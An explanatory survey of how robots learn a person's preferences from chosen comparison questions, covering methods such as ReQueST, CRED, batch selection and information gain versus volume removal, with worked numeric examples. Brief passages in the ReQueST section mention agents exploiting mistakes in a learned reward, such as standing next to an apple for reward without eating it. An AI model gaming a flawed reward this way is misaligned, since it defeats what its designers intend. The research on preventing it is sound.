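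EnQuery, a method for mobile robots, produces varied behaviours by training several policies side by side. In their 2024 paper of that name, de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz made four copies of a trained navigation policy and trained them further with a penalty for choosing similar actions. This penalty shrinks near the goal so that all four policies still reach it. A second penalty discourages driving in loops, which some copies had started doing because it made their actions less similar. The four policies reached the goal 91% of the time, compared with 94% for the original.

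Both trajectories in a question then have the same start, goal and obstacles, so a preference between them must come from how the robot drives. The researchers compared this with random four-second clips from different scenes. A scripted teacher always preferred the option that kept farther from a person. The table shows how close the trained robot came to the person on average.

| | After 15 answers | After 60 answers |
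|---|---|---|
| EnQuery | 3.2 m | 2.1 m |
| Random clips | 2.5 m | 2.7 m |

Without any preference training, the distance was 1.2 m. EnQuery's reward model also predicted answers better than the random-clip model up to about 18 questions, and worse after that. Four policies can show only a limited range of behaviour, which may explain why the random-clip model predicted better with more questions. The test also changed two things at once, because EnQuery showed complete trajectories and the random-clip method showed short clips.

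A language model can supply examples before the agent has practised. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to write trajectories for early comparisons and then to make a worse version of a preferred trajectory by changing one important step. In the coffee task, the two versions might be identical until the cup tips beside the laptop, so the reward model can attribute the preference to that step. But another language-model check, rather than a person, confirms that the edited version is worse, so an owner with unusual tastes might disagree.

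### Judging danger without running it

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to spill coffee on a laptop to learn that doing so is bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that avoids this, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The agent first learns a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen after each action. It then uses the model to generate videos of events that have never happened for the person to judge.

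ReQueST generates four kinds of behaviour: some with a high predicted reward, some with a low one, some on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and some unlike anything the person has judged before. The high-reward ones reveal mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit. A setting controls how far the optimiser may depart from realistic behaviour to make the examples more informative. In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting any during reward learning. However, a program rather than a person gave all the answers, and the environment model was learned from random exploration that could itself have been unsafe.

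Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with people. In one version of the apple game, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. The work went as follows:

1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, trying to stay away from the edge. Their 15,000 trajectories trained a model that predicts the next images from the agent's actions.
2. The model generated 500 random videos. One contractor spent eight hours drawing a curve for each, which rose as the agent neared an apple and went negative near the edge. These curves trained the first reward model.
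3. The program optimised 200 more videos for very high or very low predicted reward, and one contractor judged them in two hours.
4. In the real game, the agent used the model to try out 128 random plans of 100 steps. It carried out the first 50 steps of the best plan, then planned again.

The process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all the falls during training were the contractors' mistakes in step 1. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. The learned reward also needed a hand-written bonus for eating, because an agent trained on the curves alone would have learned to stand next to an apple.

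This division of labour suits a robot with one owner, because only the ten hours of judgements have to come from the owner. Other people can supply the 160 hours of exploration, which teach the robot how the world works, and that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves, roughly a third of the total.

ReQueST relies on the person recognising danger and, to some extent, on danger building up gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there are no nearly unsafe states to learn from. They suggest practising with plastic cups, but did not test the method on a real robot.

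### Changing the surroundings

A question can be uninformative because of where the objects are. If the laptop is in a far corner, 60 cm from both routes, the careful owner's total is 2 for the wide route and 3 for the direct one, and the hurried owner's totals are −4 and −2. Both prefer the direct route, so the robot can't tell from the answer which owner it has. It can when the laptop is beside the direct route, because the two owners then disagree.

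*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the robot search for surroundings that expose such disagreements. The search has an inner and an outer part. In the inner part, the program draws many sets of reward weights from its current belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. It then plans the best trajectory for each set and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.

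The outer part changes the scene and repeats the inner part. Trying every arrangement of the desk would take too long, so the program uses *Bayesian optimisation*. It fits a Gaussian process to the scenes tried so far, which predicts how informative a new scene θ will be, μ(θ), and how uncertain that prediction is, σ(θ). It next tries the scene with the highest value of

μ(θ) + κσ(θ)

where κ sets how much the search favours unfamiliar scenes. After a fixed number of attempts, the person sees the best pair found, in the scene where the program found it.

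In one test task, the coffee problem on a cluttered table, the program could rearrange the laptop, phone, fruit and other objects. In another, a delivery robot chose a route, and the program could change the surface of each street. In simulation, removing either the varied weights or the choice of scene made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing scenes at random was usually worse too, although random movements in random scenes did well on the delivery task.

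Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The first alternative showed random movements in random scenes. The second kept one scene and showed the best behaviour under the current average weights, with some random variation. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and true reward over many combinations of feature values. All figures are medians.

| | CRED | Random movements, random scenes | Current best, one scene |
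|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Easy to choose (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's leads were statistically significant except for its accuracy lead over random scenes on the table task, where a few participants may have ignored the instructions. An accuracy of 0.97 from six answers is impressive, but the task suited the method. The researchers supplied the right features and told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. They also chose the "true" weights, including a penalty for passing over electronics 20 times as large as the one for fruit, so the score partly reflects how well the instructions conveyed those weights. Tung and colleagues name computing time as the main limitation, because every scene the program tries requires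 a new set of plans.

### Asking several questions at once

After each answer, the robot usually updates its belief and scores all the candidates again while the owner waits. It can save time by choosing a batch of questions, asking them all and then updating once. But the ten highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical. If they all compare a pass at 10 cm from the laptop with one at about 30 cm, the first answer makes most of the other questions redundant.

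*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposed several ways to add variety. The most successful, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions. It finds the two that are most alike, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

Their later work with Anari uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. Each question i has a score qᵢ, its information gain, and each pair has a similarity Sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The similarity depends on how close the two questions are in feature differences, meaning the features of one option minus those of the other. With the simplest settings, the probability of choosing questions 1 and 2 together is proportional to the determinant

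q₁² q₂² (1 − S₁₂²)

The first part is large when both questions are informative, and the second falls to zero as the questions become identical. Suppose questions 1 and 2 are both about distance from the laptop and score 0.50 and 0.48 bits, while question 3 is about tilt and scores 0.35 bits.

| Pair | Similarity | Sum of scores | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.030 |
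| 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.028 |

The two laptop questions have the highest total score, but the determinant is five times as large for one laptop question and the tilt question. Checking every possible batch of ten from 200 candidates would require computing about 22 million billion determinants, so the program builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that makes the determinant largest.

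Biyik and colleagues tested this method with 100 simulated users per task. It learned fastest on four of the five tasks, and successive elimination was fastest on the fifth. Simply taking the top ten questions was the worst method overall.

Choosing questions in batches of ten took about 3 seconds per question, while composing pairs one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds. Batching accounts for only part of that difference, because the slower method also had no ready-made pool to choose from. Taking the top ten without checking for variety took almost as long as the determinant method, so most of the half-minute per batch must be spent updating the belief and scoring the pool. A robot that chose single questions from the same pool would therefore need roughly half a minute for each.

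Batching requires more answers, because the robot chooses later questions in a batch before it has the replies to earlier ones. Bıyık and Sadigh proved that, under idealised assumptions, a batch method with batches of size b needs at most b times as many questions as asking one at a time. The proof assumes that the robot learns from only one question in each batch, so the actual increase should be much smaller. In their simplest simulation, where composing questions one at a time worked well, it needed fewer answers than any batch method.

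Batches suit one owner less than a group, whose members could answer different questions at the same time. With 20 answers in batches of ten, the robot adapts its questions only once. The ten people who tested successive elimination answered 150 questions per task, and the learned driving looked sensible after about 70. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the robot usually learns the most from the first answers.

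### Simulated clips and real motions

Simulation lets the robot show a near miss without risking the laptop. Bıyık and Sadigh warn that the search for good questions must not try out unsafe actions when the machine is safety-critical. But a clip leaves out some of what a person would notice beside the real robot. Participants in the CRED study saw arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, so they could judge the robot's route but not its motor noise or how it feels to sit beside a moving arm.

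The way a person views a behaviour may affect their answer. For *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people simulated robots driving past a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in video from above and in video from that person's position. Between any two views, answers to the same pair agreed only 67 to 69% of the time.

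Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of this. Someone who picks their true favourite 80% of the time would agree with their earlier answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, even if the view made no difference. The study never repeated a question in the same view, so it can't separate inconsistency from the effect of the view. When answers did differ, people tended to choose shorter and straighter paths on a flat screen than in virtual reality, sometimes with the robot closer to the person. The researchers did not test whether this pattern was statistically significant.

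The robots trained on these answers also behaved differently. On average, those trained on the virtual-reality answers came within 1.33 m of the person, and those trained on answers about the overhead video came within 1.20 m. A robot trained without any preferences came within 1.25 m, so training on the overhead-video answers made the robot pass slightly closer than using no answers at all. De Heuvel and colleagues recommend using one interface throughout. That keeps the answers comparable, but an owner who has only watched from above may still find the real robot too close.

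## Scoring questions by how much they tell about the reward

The robot uses a score to rank its candidate questions. Most scores estimate how much the answer will reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Some also account for how hard the question is for the person to answer, and those that don't can favour useless questions.

### Entropy and the bit

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

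H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in *bits*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If one of two outcomes has a 95% chance, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because guessing the likelier outcome will usually be right. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions, answered correctly, would identify the right one.

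Reward weights vary continuously, so their entropy is an integral rather than a sum. This entropy depends on the units of the weights, but the fall in entropy after an answer does not.

### Three questions about four possible rewards

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 25% to each of four reward functions, R1 to R4. It can ask question A, B or C. Each question shows the owner two behaviours, and the table gives the chance that the owner picks the first one under each reward function.

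| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Question B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Question C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the coffee task, question A might show two almost identical ways of carrying the coffee. Question B might compare the wide route with the direct one, if R1 and R2 put a high weight on clearance. Question C might compare a very long detour with the wide route, if only R1 makes the detour worthwhile.

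The robot asks question B, and the owner answers "first". The table shows the two steps of the usual update.

| | Before the answer | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25% | 23.75% | 47.5% |
| R2 | 25% | 23.75% | 47.5% |
| R3 | 25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| R4 | 25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |

The entropy of the belief falls from 2 bits to 1.29, an information gain of 0.71 bits. The answer "second" would give the same gain but leave R3 and R4 as the probable rewards.

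The gain from question C depends on the answer. The answer "first" has a 27.5% chance and would raise the probability of R1 to 86%, reducing the entropy by 1.21 bits. The more likely answer, "second", would nearly rule out R1 but leave the other three equally likely, reducing the entropy by only 0.32 bits. The average gain is 0.56 bits. Neither answer to question A would change the belief, so its gain is zero.

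This average is the *information gain* of a question Q:

gain(Q) = H(w) − average over answers q of H(w | q)

Here w stands for the unknown reward weights, H(w) is the entropy of the current belief, and H(w | q) is the entropy after hearing answer q.

### The robot's uncertainty and the person's

Calculating information gain this way means updating the belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. There is an easier way, because information gain is symmetric. As Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) explain in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, the answer provides as much information about the reward as the reward would provide about the answer. The formula can therefore be turned round:

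gain(Q) = H(q) − average over w of H(q | w)

H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. H(q | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward exactly, because the person may hesitate or make mistakes. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person finds easy to give.

| | Robot's uncertainty | Person's own uncertainty | Information gain |
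|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Question B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Question C | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Zhou and Biyik trace the idea to Lindley's work on experiments in 1956 and MacKay's on choosing training data in 1992. Bıyık and colleagues applied it to robot rewards in 2019. Their program draws M weight vectors from the belief and computes

gain(Q) ≈ (1/M) × sum over w and q of P(q | Q, w) × log₂[P(q | Q, w) / P̄(q)]

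P(q | Q, w) is the chance of answer q under one sampled weight vector, and P̄(q) is its average over all M vectors. For question B, each of the four rewards contributes 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5), which is 0.71 bits, the same as before. With 100 sampled vectors and a pool of 500,000 pairs, the robot must compute 50 million of these chances for each question it asks, but each takes only a few operations.

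The score depends on the answer model. Suppose two behaviours differ by 1 point under each sampled reward, and half of the sampled rewards favour each behaviour. A robot that assumes a reliability of β = 3 scores this question at 0.72 bits. If the owner really answers with β = 1, the question is harder for them than the robot assumes and provides only 0.16 bits.

### Volume removal

Before information gain, the usual criterion in robotics was *volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced to reward learning in 2017. It treats the belief as a volume of 1. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probabilities as usual but does not rescale them, and the amount by which their total falls short of 1 counts as removed. After the answer to question B, the second column of the belief table adds up to 50%, so the answer removed half of the volume.

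In general, the person gives answer q with probability P̄(q), and that answer leaves a share P̄(q) of the volume. The expected volume removed is therefore

score(Q) = 1 − sum over q of P̄(q)²

If people never made mistakes, the removed volume would consist of rewards that the answer had ruled out, and volume removal would rank two-option questions in the same order as information gain. Because real answers can be mistaken, the two criteria can rank questions very differently. An answer to question A cuts the probability of each of the four rewards from 25% to 12.5%. This removes half of the volume, but rescaling restores every reward to 25%, so the robot learns nothing. Question A still scores 0.5, the same as question B and higher than question C, which is informative but scores 0.40.

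Bıyık and colleagues showed that the problem goes further: no question can score higher than one that shows the same behaviour twice. For two options, let p be the average chance of the answer "first". Then

score = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

The squared term cannot be negative, so the score is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only when p = ½. If the two behaviours are identical, each has a 50% chance of being chosen under every reward, so p = ½ and the score is ½. With K options, the maximum is likewise 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one behaviour always reach it. The published proof averages the squared chances instead of squaring the average, but identical behaviours reach the maximum either way. Under information gain, identical behaviours score zero, the lowest possible value.

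Yet volume removal had worked reasonably well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisers. The score has many local peaks, and an optimiser that gets stuck on one may find a more informative question than the one with the highest score.

Questions that compare near-identical behaviours are almost as much of a problem as those that compare identical ones. In the 2019 paper's example, a robot is learning how fast its owner would like it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the favourite. Volume removal can lead the robot to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because the answer would halve the range, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

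If the reward falls by 1 point for every metre per second away from the favourite speed, the two options never differ by more than 0.2 points. Even an owner with a clear favourite therefore picks the better option only 55% of the time, and the answer provides about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at the same point and gets the same volume-removal score, but its answer provides about 0.76 bits.

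### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. For each task, they created 100 artificial users with random reward weights, whose mistakes followed the answer model. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions than to the other criterion's, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than to random questions.

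These tests used a fixed pool of random pairs, so the program could not create a pair of identical behaviours. When the researchers let an optimiser create the pairs on three of the tasks, the program again learned faster with information gain.

Adding the "about equal" option helped volume removal considerably, because identical behaviours no longer get the highest possible score, but information gain still did better. The formula from the section on answer models suggests why. With the noticeable difference δ set to 1, volume removal still gives two identical behaviours a score of 0.64, but gives only 0.5 to a question that splits the rewards in half and that everyone can answer with certainty, because nobody would ever choose "about equal".

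The researchers then tested both criteria with people. Fifteen participants taught the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 taught a real Fetch arm. In each task, a participant answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, mixed in random order, without knowing which criterion had chosen each question. After each answer, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the two behaviours apart.

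| | Driving | Tossing | Fetch arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain questions easier | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.005) | Not significant |
| Preferred the resulting behaviour | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

For the last row, participants compared two trajectories at the end of the study, one optimised for each learned reward. The researchers left out the Fetch arm because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

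The final comparison is the most valuable, because it measures whether people got behaviour they liked. It shows that information gain is better than volume removal, which can favour pointless questions. But the study did not test random questions, so it does not show how much either criterion improves on them. According to Bıyık and colleagues, one participant in an earlier study of volume removal found it tricky to work out what the questions were meant to establish.

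### Predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement

Information gain needs a good sample of the belief, which is hard to get for a neural network. Many systems therefore use simpler scores.

*Predictive entropy* is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, H(q), without subtracting the owner's uncertainty. A single network can compute it, and it is highest for pairs where the network gives each option about a 50% chance. But a high score can mean either that the robot doesn't know what the owner wants, as in question B, or that the owner has no clear preference, as in question A. Both questions get the maximum score of 1 bit. Volume removal has the same fault, and for two options it ranks questions in the same order as predictive entropy.

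*Ensemble disagreement* compares the predictions of several reward models. In the version that Zhou and Biyik describe, each model predicts which behaviour the person will prefer, and the score is the variance of these predictions. The score can be as high when the models differ slightly as when they differ greatly. Suppose two models give the first behaviour a 51% chance of being preferred and two others give it 49%. If each model predicts only the likelier behaviour, the predictions are split as evenly as they are for question B, but the answer provides only 0.0003 bits of information.

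Taking the variance of the predicted chances avoids most of this problem. Questions A, B and C score 0, 0.20 and 0.15, the same order as under information gain. The two criteria can still differ when the chances are close to 0% or 100%. If half the models predict 45% and half predict 55%, the variance is the same as if half predict 0% and half predict 10%. The information gain is about 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.05 in the second, because an answer to which some models give a 0% chance is strong evidence against those models.

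A small ensemble can also miss real uncertainty. Suppose one in ten of the rewards in the belief would reverse the predicted answer. If five networks were sampled independently from that belief, there would be a 59% chance that all five predicted the majority answer and the ensemble showed no disagreement. Information gain computed from the same five networks would miss this uncertainty too.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF and the four other methods with each of the three criteria. Information gain gave the best predictions overall, followed by disagreement and then predictive entropy. It was also the only criterion with which all five methods did at least about as well as with random questions.

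### Choosing one question at a time

With each of these criteria, the robot chooses greedily, asking the highest-scoring question at each step. Finding the best complete plan, with a follow-up for every possible answer, is too hard in general. The usual justification for choosing greedily is a theorem in *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2011).

The theorem applies to any score that accumulates over questions and meets two conditions. *Adaptive monotonicity* means another question never reduces the expected total. *Adaptive submodularity* means a question's expected benefit never increases as more answers come in, whatever they are. Golovin and Krause illustrate these diminishing returns with sensors that each cover part of an area. A new sensor adds less when others already cover part of its area.

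The argument compares the greedy robot with the best possible plan of k questions:

1. At any point, the greedy robot's total falls short of the best plan's by some gap.

2. If the robot now carried out the whole of the best plan, it would close the gap. The plan has k questions, and by diminishing returns none of them has a higher expected benefit later than it has now. At least one question must therefore close 1/k of the gap immediately.

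3. The greedy robot picks the question with the highest immediate benefit, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap each time. After ℓ questions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^ℓ of the original, which is less than e^(−ℓ/k).

The greedy robot therefore achieves at least 63% of the best plan's expected total when both ask the same number of questions. With twice as many questions as the plan, it achieves at least 86%, and with three times as many, at least 95%. If the robot can only be sure of finding questions at least half as good as the best one available, the guarantee for equal numbers drops to 39%. This weaker guarantee also holds when the robot's starting belief is wrong, provided that the error never distorts a question's score by more than a corresponding factor.

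Volume removal meets the conditions. Bıyık and Sadigh note that, in reward learning, the guarantee also assumes that the answer model is correct, the sampled weights represent the belief exactly, and the search finds the highest-scoring question. Even then, the guarantee applies to volume before rescaling, and Bıyık and colleagues concede that it therefore guarantees little about learning. For example, a robot that asked question A ten times would remove 99.9% of the volume and still assign all four rewards equal probability.

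Information gain has no such guarantee. The 2019 paper claimed one, but Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim in the longer version they released in 2020, because information gain is submodular but not *adaptively* submodular. Questions B and C show the difference. At the start, question C is worth 0.56 bits. If the robot asks question B first, the value of question C falls to 0.40 bits on average, as diminishing returns require. But if the owner answers "first" to question B, the main uncertainty left is between R1 and R2, which question C can settle, so its value rises to 0.71 bits. The theorem requires that a question's value never rise, whatever the owner answers, so step 2 of the argument fails.

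Greedy information gain may still work well without a guarantee, and Pallone and colleagues found conditions under which it is exactly optimal over any number of questions. They assume that the person's chance of a mistake depends only on which option they truly prefer, not on how close the options are, and that the robot can always construct options that split its belief in the best proportion. If the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, a comparison can provide at most 0.71 bits, which it does by splitting the belief in half. A robot that can do this every time gains nothing by planning ahead. Placing each of three weights in the correct tenth of its range takes about 10 bits, so at this rate the robot would need at least 14 answers on average.

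A slightly uneven split loses little information. If there is a 40% probability that the person prefers one option and a 60% probability that they prefer the other, the question still provides 0.69 bits. In simulations, Pallone and colleagues also found that greedy information gain did about as well as a much slower method that directly minimised wrong predictions.

The assumption about mistakes does not hold under the Bradley–Terry model. A robot with a fixed pool of trajectories may also have no pair that splits its belief evenly. The result therefore supports greedy choice most strongly when the robot can compose its own questions and keep them easy to answer.

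Information gain about the weights also counts distinctions that don't affect the best behaviour. If R1 and R2 both make the wide route best, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart, but a question that does so can still score well. Information gain can instead be measured over groups of rewards with the same best behaviour, though *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) showed that greedily maximising this measure can perform poorly when answers contain errors. The paper proposed another criterion that has a performance guarantee. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) extends information gain to criteria based on the behaviour that a reward produces.

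## When chosen questions beat random ones

A robot that scores every candidate question needs more computing time than one that picks pairs at random, and the owner may have to wait. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the owner has to answer fewer questions or the robot behaves better. It usually reduces the number of answers needed when the reward has only a few unknown weights, but results with neural networks are mixed.

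### Rewards with few weights

Tung and colleagues' delivery robot learned more accurately from chosen questions than from random ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues needed fewer than half as many answers to personalise a language model when they chose the questions. Bose and colleagues, who also worked with a language model, saved only about one question. Both language-model systems learn a short list of numbers about each user, so their results give little evidence about training a complete reward network.

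Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, tested question selection on a simulated driving task. They sampled 200 possible rewards, each a weighted sum of features, found the best policy for each, and let the program choose its questions from all 19,900 pairs of policies. Choosing questions by their own criterion led to better policies with fewer questions than choosing at random, and choosing by information gain did almost as well.

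In another of their tests, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The true reward was again a weighted sum of features, yet choosing questions by information gain did slightly worse than choosing them at random. So chosen questions don't always beat random ones, even when there are few weights to learn.

### Neural rewards

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They compared this method with random selection, using 700 scripted answers for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent perform worse than choosing at random.

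Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, compared choosing questions at random with choosing them by disagreement or predictive entropy. Both criteria beat random selection at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, but neither did better than random on two simpler tasks, Walker and Cheetah. Lee and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2018 when training agents to play Atari games from demonstrations and preferences.

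Zhou and Biyik's 2026 tests show how much the advantage of chosen questions depends on how a network represents uncertainty. Each of their five methods learned once with questions chosen by information gain and once with random questions. The table shows how much choosing the questions improved predictions over the whole session, measured by the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve.

| Method | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
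|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

When a crowd of real people answered, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Even with scripted answers, policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whether the questions were chosen or random.

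### Badly measured uncertainty

One explanation for these results is that disagreement between the networks is a poor measure of their uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation, and it misses real uncertainty even more often with three networks than with five. If each network only picks a winner, three networks can split only two to one. The score is then the same whether a question divides the plausible rewards evenly or one network is an outlier.

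Networks also tend to make different predictions for clips unlike anything in their training data, such as a robot twitching on its back. The person's answer may remove those differences without helping a robot that already stays upright.

Better uncertainty estimates would not necessarily make choosing questions more useful. Of Zhou and Biyik's five methods, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, meaning its stated probabilities best matched how often its predictions were right, but it gained little from chosen questions, perhaps because it already learned well from random ones. The five-network ensemble gained the most, although five networks are a very rough sample of the possible rewards.

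### A question whose answer changes nothing

Even with perfect uncertainty estimates, a robot can learn about parts of the reward that don't affect what it will do. The earlier example had four equally likely rewards, R1 to R4. Suppose the robot can use only the wide route or the direct route on the real desk. The wide route is better by 3 points under R1 and R2, and the direct route is better by the same amount under R3 and R4. Question B compares the two routes. A new question, D, compares a level carry with a slightly faster one in which the cup tilts. R1 and R3 put a high weight on tilt, while R2 and R4 put almost none.

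| Chance of the answer "first" | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Question D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both questions provide 0.71 bits about the reward. If the owner answers "first" to question D, the probabilities of R1 and R3 rise to 47.5% each, and those of R2 and R4 fall to 2.5% each. The wide route still has a 50% chance of being best. The cup tilts by the same amount on both routes, so the robot has used a question without learning which route to take.

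### Expected value of information

The most direct remedy is to score a question by how much its answer should improve the robot's behaviour. Let G(π) be the total reward that policy π collects. The *expected value of information* is

value(Q) = sum over answers q of P(q) × max over π of E[G(π) | q] − max over π of E[G(π)]

The first term is the expected reward if the robot hears the answer and then picks the best policy. The second is the expected reward if it doesn't ask.

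Before asking any questions, the robot has a 50% chance of taking the wrong route and losing 3 points, an expected loss of 1.5 points. After question B, the chance of a mistake falls to 5% and the expected loss to 0.15 points, so the question is worth 1.35 points. Question D leaves the expected loss at 1.5 points, so it is worth nothing.

Christiano et al. and Lee et al. both call this criterion the ideal, but neither group used it. The calculation is manageable for a robot that chooses from a bank of trajectories, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to train a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate question.

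A robot that looks only one question ahead can also miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the wide route is best, either wrong choice would be equally bad, and the owner answers correctly 73% of the time. If the owner picks the direct route, the probability that it is best rises only from 5% to 12%. The robot would take the wide route whatever the owner said, so the question has no immediate value. Three such answers in a row would change the robot's choice, but it would never ask the first question if it asked only those with immediate value.

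### Maximum regret

In 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a criterion that avoids imagining every answer. It looks for two plausible rewards for which confusing one with the other would be costly. In the form that *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* gives, the robot picks the weights w_A and w_B that maximise

P(w_A) × P(w_B) × [R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) + R_B(ξ_B) − R_B(ξ_A)]

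Here ξ_A is the best trajectory under w_A, and ξ_B is the best under w_B. The bracket adds two losses: what an owner with weights w_A would lose if the robot took ξ_B, and what an owner with weights w_B would lose if it took ξ_A. The robot then asks the owner to compare ξ_A with ξ_B.

For R1 and R3, the score is 0.25 × 0.25 × (3 + 3) = 0.375. For R1 and R2 it is zero, because they share a best route. The robot therefore asks question B, which compares the wide route with the direct one. Each loss in the formula is also how much better one option would be than the other for an owner with those weights, so the criterion favours questions that such an owner would find easy.

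Wilde and colleagues showed that this method does better than information gain when the goal is to find the best trajectory. But it needs a planner that can quickly find the best trajectory for any reward. It also works only with comparisons of complete trajectories, so an owner who would rather rate a short clip could not use it.

### Information about the difference between two policies

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the policies a robot is choosing between from the questions it asks. In their example, a robot collects food for a person and can take only four steps on a grid. It could ask the person to rate the cherry, the pear, the apple and the corn. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn.

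Their method, *information-directed reward learning*, works as follows:

1. Draw several rewards from the belief and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.

2. Choose the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain:

   π₁, π₂ = the pair that maximises H(G(π) − G(π′))

3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about that difference:

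   Q = the question that maximises I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer)

   I is information gain, measured here about the difference in total reward instead of the weights.

4. Update the belief and repeat.

The robot can estimate G(π) by multiplying the estimated reward in each state by how often the policy visits it, then adding up the results. If the reward is modelled as a Gaussian process and each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, the difference in G between two policies has a Gaussian distribution. The robot chooses the two policies whose difference has the largest variance, then the question that would reduce that variance most. It can calculate both the variance and the reduction exactly.

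Lindner and colleagues considered measuring information about which policy is best, but that would count distinctions between policies that are almost equally good. Measuring information about the difference in total reward between two policies gives priority to pairs where choosing the wrong one would lose more reward. It also partly solves the problem with expected value, because an answer can provide information about the difference even when it isn't enough to change the robot's choice.

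In the corridor test, a program rated clips of two simulated robots, one that swims and one with four legs. The table shows how far the trained policy fell short of the best after 20 ratings, so lower is better.

| | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information-directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
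| Information-directed, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

The information-directed method first asked about clips near the starting point, then about places further along as the policy learned to move. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. The information-directed method produced much better policies without necessarily learning more accurate weights overall, because the weights only had to be accurate where they affected the robot's choices.

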